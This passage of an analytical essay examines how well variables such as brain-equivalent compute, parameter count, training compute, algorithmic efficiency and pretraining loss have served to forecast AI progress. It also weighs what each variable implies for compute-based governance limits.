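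Experience in robotics supported the link between hardware and ability. Computers that ran a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and computers a hundred times faster could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text had also improved in step with hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines would arrive at a rate "paced by the growth of computing power". This was a minority view when he first formed it in the early 1970s. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, but Moravec was right that those computers were far too weak.

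The predicted dates held up less well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in ten years. By the end of that decade, the estimate was 20 years. The target also rose, from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a target 100 times higher takes ten years longer to reach.

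By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed the 1980s target of 10 trillion operations per second, and none came close to human intelligence. AI researchers did not have the use of those machines, however, which weakens this evidence against Moravec. The forecast of hardware prices held up rather well. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, found recent prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates, although Moravec had by then pushed back the date for matching the brain. Moravec's evidence that ability rises with hardware stopped at programs for finding objects in clutter, which need about 10 billion instructions per second. The forecast extended that relationship by another four orders of magnitude.

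Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also based a forecast on the brain in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a mind, rather than to run one as Moravec had. The forecast was for transformative AI, which Cotra defines in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

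Cotra made several estimates of the training compute required for transformative AI. Some were based on the brain and the length of the tasks a model must learn, and one was based on all the computation that evolution had performed. Cotra weighted these estimates and compared them with projected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's comparison of AI forecasts lists Cotra's report as giving a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median date of 2052. By 2022 Cotra's personal median had moved to about 2040, partly because Cotra had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. This changed the outcome being forecast rather than the compute trend.

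Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that Cotra's Bio Anchors report predicted the growth in spending and the price of computing fairly well. Its large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra assumed would improve by about 30 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI's later data, it improved by about 200 per cent a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that the report implied. The review estimates that effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

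The low estimate came mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute newer image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra's model was built around the right general quantity, but this input tracked progress on a task that had become easy, where researchers had already found most of the savings.

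Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the component that had received the least time, so a reader in 2020 could have spotted the weak point. The blogger nostalgebraist drew attention to this statement. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing, which made its results look too certain. Anyone who planned around the median forecast of 2052 risked preparing too late. A government that wanted safeguards ready a few years before that date would have seen no reason to start in the 2020s.

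The best-known objection, a more basic one, came from Yudkowsky (2021). *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms advances, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first follows a steady trend, and ignorance about either of the others is enough to make the forecast date unreliable. Yudkowsky also argued that the brain is an inefficient design, so a skilled builder could match it with less computing power. In a passage of that essay quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy answers that Moravec made a simpler mistake by leaving out the computing power needed for training.

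Yudkowsky correctly identified where the method could go wrong, since Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress. But the method was still useful. Bio Anchors was right that progress would come largely from scaling up training, and it made a specific estimate that critics could correct. Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, and the review finds that none had done so by early 2026. When a reviewer puts Epoch AI's growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gives 2030. That is close to what many forecasters expected in early 2026, although agreement with other forecasts is a much weaker test than agreement with events.

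Cotra has since used other variables and has again underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that AI agents would reach a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks by the end of the year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a model released weeks later had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

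### Kinds of failure

These histories contain at least four separate mistakes, and each suggests something to ask about a variable for AI risk.

| What went wrong | Example | What to ask about an AI variable |
|---|---|---|
| The limit moved elsewhere | Heat stopped clock speed, and designers added cores | What would stop this quantity from growing, and how would developers make progress then? |
| A substitute route opened | Countries put more warheads on each missile | How could the danger grow while this quantity stays level? |
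| The rule drew designs around it | Nvidia made chips that fell below one of two thresholds | What is the cheapest change that would take a model outside the rule? |
| Forecasters assumed the link to the outcome | Moravec equated brain-sized computing power with human-level ability | What evidence connects a given value to the harm? |

These kinds of failure need different remedies. For clock speed, the remedy was to measure the work that computers completed, because measuring clock speed more carefully would not have helped. AI developers' turn away from parameter count as the main route to better models belongs in the same category. For SALT I, negotiators would have had to limit warheads as well as launchers, which would have made inspection much harder. Officials can repair a rule that manufacturers design around, as they did in 2023, if they can revise it quickly. Testing an assumed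 link between the trend variable and the outcome requires evidence about the outcome itself, which more years of data on the trend variable do not supply.

MTOPS doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. The score still measured computing speed, but speeds that had once been unusual became ordinary. Fixed compute thresholds in current AI laws could become outdated in the same way. Cotra's error about algorithmic efficiency was also partly a simple underestimate, which can make a forecast wrong even when the chosen variable is sensible.

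### A trend that held

This section includes only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often trends hold. To estimate that, someone would have to collect forecasts before knowing how they turned out and then count the successes. Someone who picks cases afterward can easily find a famous failure for any method, including methods that usually work.

Forecasts of the number of transistors on a processor are a good counterexample, because they come from the same industry and the same years as the clock-speed forecasts. In 1989 Intel's engineers expected a processor in 2000 to have 50 million transistors. Seven years later Yu (1996), an Intel executive, reported that the industry was on track for 40 million and attributed the shortfall to the cost of making larger chips, not to any technical obstacle. In December 2000 Intel forecast more than 400 million within a decade, and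 in June 2001 it forecast a billion in about 2007. Intel's quad-core processors of 2007 had up to 820 million, according to Techgage's *Intel's Fundamental Advance in Transistor Design Extends Moore's Law, Computing Performance*.

Intel's 2001 announcement forecast a transistor count that was about 22 per cent too high and a clock speed more than four times the actual figure. Both forecasts extended long exponential trends, and both came from people who knew the technology better than almost anyone. After voltages stopped falling, engineers could keep adding transistors as long as they did not run them all faster, but raising the clock speed made every switching transistor use more power. A forecaster who knew what each trend depended on had reason to trust the transistor forecast more than the clock speed forecast, even though the two trends had looked equally reliable on a graph.

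## Parameter count and training compute

From 2020 to 2022, AI developers advertised language models by their number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022. Companies published the number, so models were easy to compare, and bigger models did score higher on tests. But extrapolating parameter count was already risky. GPT-3 was about 117 times the size of GPT-2 and came out 15 months later. At that pace, a model with 20 trillion parameters would have come out by August 2021. PaLM came out eight months after that date and had less than 3 per cent as many.

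### Why a smaller model can be better

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Training must also work out how to change each parameter. To do this, the training procedure goes backwards through the model and calculates how the error depends on the values passing through it and how the error depends on the parameters. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as reading the token did, which adds 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

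C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. The formula omits some work, mainly the comparisons a model makes between tokens in a long passage, but for large models and passages of moderate length the omission is small.

A developer with a fixed budget can thus train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded instead that the same increase in compute should be split equally, with size and text each growing by about 3.2 times. The team tested this conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla on roughly the same budget as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher.

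| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

Chinchilla answered about 67.5 per cent of the questions in Massive Multitask Language Understanding correctly, against 60 per cent for Gopher, although it had a quarter as many parameters. The formula gives Chinchilla 17 per cent more compute, but that cannot fully explain its higher score, because Chinchilla also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and a larger compute budget. A forecaster who ranked the three models by parameter count would have wrongly expected Chinchilla to be the least capable.

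### What parameter count still measures

Later designs made parameter count harder to interpret. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, but the N in the compute formula is the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. If a model has 800 billion parameters and uses an eighth of them for each token, processing a token takes about as much compute as in an ordinary model with 100 billion. Both counts are correct, but a chart that mixes them doesn't show a meaningful trend.

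Distillation also breaks the link between size and ability. A small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", which can teach it more per operation than ordinary text does. According to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Meta used the same technique to train the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. Neither the student's size nor its own training compute reflects the compute used to train the teacher.

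The cost of serving customers also favours small models. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes, so running it uses more compute in total than training did once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For Chinchilla that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer that expects heavy use can save money by building a smaller model and training it on more text than DeepMind's proportions recommend, which developers call overtraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by that standard. A smaller model also saves money in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many attempts.

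OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the figures in circulation in 2026 are guesses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. Nesov had earlier guessed 650 billion, working partly from what Anthropic charges and the profit it probably makes. With r for the number of tokens per parameter, the compute formula becomes

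C ≈ 6 × r × N².

The earlier guess, which assumed 120 tokens per parameter, gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new one, which assumes 60, gives 7 × 10²⁵. Moderate changes in two uncertain inputs cut the compute estimate to about a quarter. Inferring parameter count from compute is no more reliable. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 530 billion active parameters at 60 tokens per parameter, but only about 90 billion at 2,000, which is a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

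Parameter count remains useful for judging who could run a model whose parameters the developer has published. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory and a trillion take up 2,000, even if the model uses only a few of them for each token. The worrying trend here is a fall in the number of parameters needed for a dangerous ability. If that continues, more people will be able to run such a model on their own machines, where no company can monitor them.

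### Measuring and extending training compute

Training compute is a better variable than parameter count because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the model's size. An outsider who doesn't know either can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 25,000 of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

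An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can roughly double its FLOP count with the same chips in the same time. Nesov now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, whereas the earlier guess assumed 8-bit.

Estimates also differ in which work they include. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and later training, but not the compute other models use to generate training text. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Standard counts also omit reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer of Kimi K2 went further and used models to build whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Two models with the same published count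 can therefore have required very different amounts of compute.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining compute was growing four to five times a year. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, but from a low base. For OpenAI's o1, it was probably less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. From that level, it would overtake pretraining compute in about four to seven months at those rates. That growth has to slow once reasoning training accounts for most training compute. By then, a series that counted only pretraining would omit more than half of the total.

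For years these problems hardly mattered. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and developers mostly used more compute to scale up the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. These capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

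A trend line of frontier models' scores against training compute exaggerates the effect of compute, because developers were improving their methods at the same time. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that Meta had trained with a single recipe and found that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Across the frontier, scores rose by 0.55 points a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period, attributing the whole rise to compute would imply that a tenfold increase adds 0.84 points, more than double the figure from Meta's models.

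That forecaster would still predict well while compute and methods kept improving together. The error would become apparent if compute stopped growing, for example because of a chip shortage or a legal cap. The forecaster would expect progress to stop, but by Ho and colleagues' estimate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, progress equal to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years with no increase in training compute.

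### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. DeepMind raised it with Chinchilla, which was better than an earlier model trained with similar compute. Effective compute, the quantity in Cotra's forecast, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold.

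The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who describe a model's capability score as

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Then they took the models that had set new records for capability, left out the distilled ones, and subtracted the part of each score that compute explained. What remained was b, which rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that kept its old methods could have achieved the same gain only by multiplying its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

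In this method, efficiency is whatever compute does not explain. If k is too low, the method attributes too little to compute, so b appears to rise faster. Each point of b also converts into more compute, because the formula divides by k. LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which yields a gain of about 20-fold a year, while LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which yields fourfold. With statistical error included, the three families give a range from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

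Patel and Han measured efficiency by experiment and got a much lower number. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of training text. The collections range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to a far larger set that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were nearly independent, so together they give a gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Sixfold annual growth would have given more than 46,000-fold over the same period.

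Patel and Han tested only published pretraining methods, in runs a ten-millionth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Ho and colleagues compared finished models, so their larger figure also includes secret methods and the move to reasoning models, which they regard as an algorithmic improvement. A forecaster who wants to know what frontier companies can do with a given budget needs a figure closer to Ho and colleagues', despite its wide range. Patel and Han's figure is a better guide to how much published pretraining methods help someone with few chips.

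Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. In their view, its main contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory. An experiment with small models cannot measure that benefit. Careful filtering of text probably matters less in large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The relative contributions of text and design could therefore be quite different at the frontier. This split matters for extrapolation because the internet's supply of text is limited, and so are the gains from filtering it better. If text has driven most of the gains in pretraining, those gains will continue only if text written by models can extend the supply, which Patel and Han did not test.

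The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency can depend on the size of the training run, even when everyone agrees on what to include. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen about threefold. But if the company used its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the result might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The two figures differ because some methods work better in bigger runs. The higher figure suits a forecast in which runs keep growing, and the lower one suits a forecast in which compute stays constant. Davidson expects the difference to be small, because companies probably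 measure their progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.

### What 10²⁶ FLOP buys three years later

If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the compute needed to match a given model after t years is its original compute divided by g^t, so the result depends heavily on g. If g is 6, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, slightly less than Gopher used.

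| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small pretraining runs | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4-fold | Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, tracking the best methods | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, using LLaMA 3.1 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

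The largest answer is more than a thousand times the smallest. For a forecaster worried about who could secretly train a dangerous model, a gap that large may determine whether a university department could do it or only a well-funded company.

These figures all assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, but the data behind the central estimate include the arrival of reasoning models, a change of method that developers cannot repeat. The figures also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test. If Davidson is right that some methods help mainly in large runs, a developer trying to recreate a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a run 216 times smaller would lose part of the gain and need more than 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

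The developer must also know the improved methods and have the improved data, which leading companies keep to themselves, so outsiders need more compute to get the same result. Distillation reduces the compute they need, because a small developer that can train on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to train that model. Models with the same overall score can also differ in particular skills. A compact model might equal an older, larger one at mathematics and coding but know less about viruses, so the compute needed to pose a particular danger could fall more slowly or faster than the table suggests.

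### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their compute estimates. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had often guessed too high. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

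Public estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had grown 4.5-fold a year from there, a leading run would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶, a fortieth of that amount, though Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶. Even so, extrapolating several years of smooth growth did not reliably predict how much compute a frontier model would need.

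The disclosure also casts doubt on public databases of training compute, at least for companies that don't publish their own numbers. The effect on estimated trends depends on whether the errors changed over time. If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute fourfold, their estimates of compute growth and gains in algorithmic efficiency would still be right. If they were right about a company's 2023 models but four times too high for its 2026 models, they would have overstated its compute growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year and understated its efficiency gains by the same factor. A measured sixfold gain would really be about 9.5-fold. Until companies release figures for individual models, an analyst can treat 10²⁶ as an upper bound for most of the 2026 Claude models and should give ranges for the rest.

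According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the low numbers to fast algorithmic progress, which has contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Laws and proposed agreements that rely on limiting the size of each run would then do little to restrain that developer.

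backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer might build a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. That is a fair point about today, but a lead of this kind shrinks every year. At sixfold a year, the requirement would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

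Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. A company's spending can grow fast while its individual training runs are modest if it trains many models, tries many ideas and serves many customers.

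Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much research compute contributes:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling research compute alone makes it about 1.9 times as fast. METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Once Tadepalli accounts for the compute that Anthropic added at the same time, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result does not depend on this particular formula.

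For a forecaster concerned with AI that automates AI research, a company's total research compute is therefore a better variable to extrapolate than the training compute of its latest model. It is also harder to find out, because spending figures combine research with serving customers and only the company knows the split. Anthropic has included this split in a set of proposed measurements and has released a first snapshot of its own. If other companies follow, outsiders could track research compute, which drives algorithmic progress, instead of inferring it from finished models.

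### Trading training for inference

Developers can also improve results with inference compute, by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it by adding reasoning training and letting the model think for longer. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI believes that the same extra compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had spent it on more pretraining. The comparison combines the effects of extra training and longer thinking, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

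Experiments on games allow a cleaner measurement. In 2021 Andy Jones trained many programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how far each could search ahead before a move. With ten times the training compute, a program could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. A developer that cut training compute a hundredfold would therefore need about 225 times as much compute during play to reach the same strength.

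Language models have no general rate at which extra thinking time substitutes for training compute. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model with extra thinking time could outperform a model 14 times its size on mathematics problems, with the same total compute. But this held only for problems the small model could already solve some of the time, and on the hardest problems more pretraining was a better use of compute. Extra attempts also help less when nobody can tell which one is right. They are more useful for finding a flaw in software, where the attacker can run the exploit to see whether it works, than for designing a pathogen, where the only real test is in a laboratory.

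The number of times someone uses a model determines whether the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the rate from Hex applied to a language model with 450 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with a tenth of the training would need 15 times as many for an equally good answer, but would save 9 × 10²⁵ operations in training. The extra operations per answer would use up that saving after about 7 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that number in a week, so its developer should train the model with more training compute. For a criminal group or a small state that needs a few thousand good answers, the extra computation would be negligible.

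Training compute is therefore least informative about users who make few requests and can spend a lot on each. Their results also depend on the tools around the model. Epoch AI shows OpenAI's o3 scoring considerably higher with tools than without them, at the same training compute. If a developer's safety tests use a small inference budget and find no dangerous ability, a user who spends a hundred times as much per task may still find one, with no change in the model's training compute.

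## Pretraining loss

Unlike training compute, which is an input, pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining. A developer can lower the loss by buying more chips, filtering its text better or improving the model's design, and an outsider who knows the loss doesn't have to find out which of these happened. Loss therefore avoids the main weakness of training compute, which is that companies keep their efficiency gains secret. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each operation.

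### How loss is calculated

Raschka explains how to turn a model's predictions into a loss: take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, then average the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose two models read "The kettle" and have to predict the next three words, "began to whistle".

| Next word | Model A's probability | Contribution to A's loss | Model B's probability | Contribution to B's loss |
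|---|---|---|---|---|
| began | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| whistle | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.07 | | 0.84 |

Model B predicts only the hardest word better than model A does, but that makes its loss a fifth lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is about 2.9 for model A and about 2.3 for model B. A model with a perplexity of 2.9 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.9 equally likely words. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

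Loss also measures compression. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Working out what a program is for helps a model predict the program's next line, so a model that gets better at such predictions has probably learned something more general.

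Average loss per token depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 on the same page. If one splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25, although neither predicts the page better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. The loss also depends on the test text, so a model trained mostly on code will look stronger when tested on code than on novels.

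### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Private code works well for this because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, reports that they called the internal codebase their best held-out test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

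Pachocki links specific losses to specific abilities. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, and the point at which reasoning in written steps became productive |
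| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects |

Pachocki matched these abilities to losses after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The last row is therefore the first real test of the method, but it doesn't list the abilities to expect.

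Pachocki proposes setting the limits as losses on this scale. Each developer would wait at a limit until its monitoring had reached the agreed milestone. Loss is practical for such a rule because a developer can track it throughout a training run and stop in time, whereas most tests of ability need a finished model. Pachocki also argues that loss has stayed informative while tests of particular abilities quickly lose their usefulness. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called loss a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

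Abu-Fadel points out that the proposal doesn't say what the first limit should be, which milestone would go with it or who would check compliance. Checking would be awkward because other developers can't measure their models on OpenAI's private code unless OpenAI shares it, and the shared code could then end up in training data. An outside body could hold a secret test text, but it would need access to every company's unreleased models.

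### Why the loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR splits OpenAI's loss curve in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2 per cent a year before the split and about 14 per cent a year after it. The fits exclude an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between about four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

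The forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in roughly five or six months at the new pace of 0.156 a year, but in about three years at the old one. Neither trend can continue forever, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, and so loss has a floor above zero. At the new pace, it would reach zero in under five years.

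One possible explanation is that AI research has sped up, perhaps because models now do much of it. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Don't Worry About the Vase also takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation on LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, and in 2026 the accumulated improvements arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could make several jumps in size in quick succession. By gw's reckoning, five or six months separated Spud from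 the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so the timing fits. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The scaling law gives some support to gw. If L = a × C^(−b), and C stands for effective compute so that better methods count as well, then

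yearly fall in loss ≈ b × L × g,

where g is the yearly growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. L itself has fallen by only about a sixth since GPT-4, so a sevenfold faster fall requires g to be at least seven times as high, unless new methods have changed b. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year before 2026, it would now have to be growing 2⁷-fold, or 128-fold, a year. If it had been growing 27-fold, the combined rate worked out above for compute and efficiency, it would now have to grow ten billionfold. That is not credible. The old slope must have been unusually shallow, as it would be if OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

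Anthropic's loss curve, released on 4 December, provides a further check. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is consistent with a backlog at OpenAI and a smaller acceleration across the industry, but two companies are too few to confirm this. If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss is better forecast from its average rate of decline over the whole period. Loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, or about 0.058 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 window in one to one and a half years.

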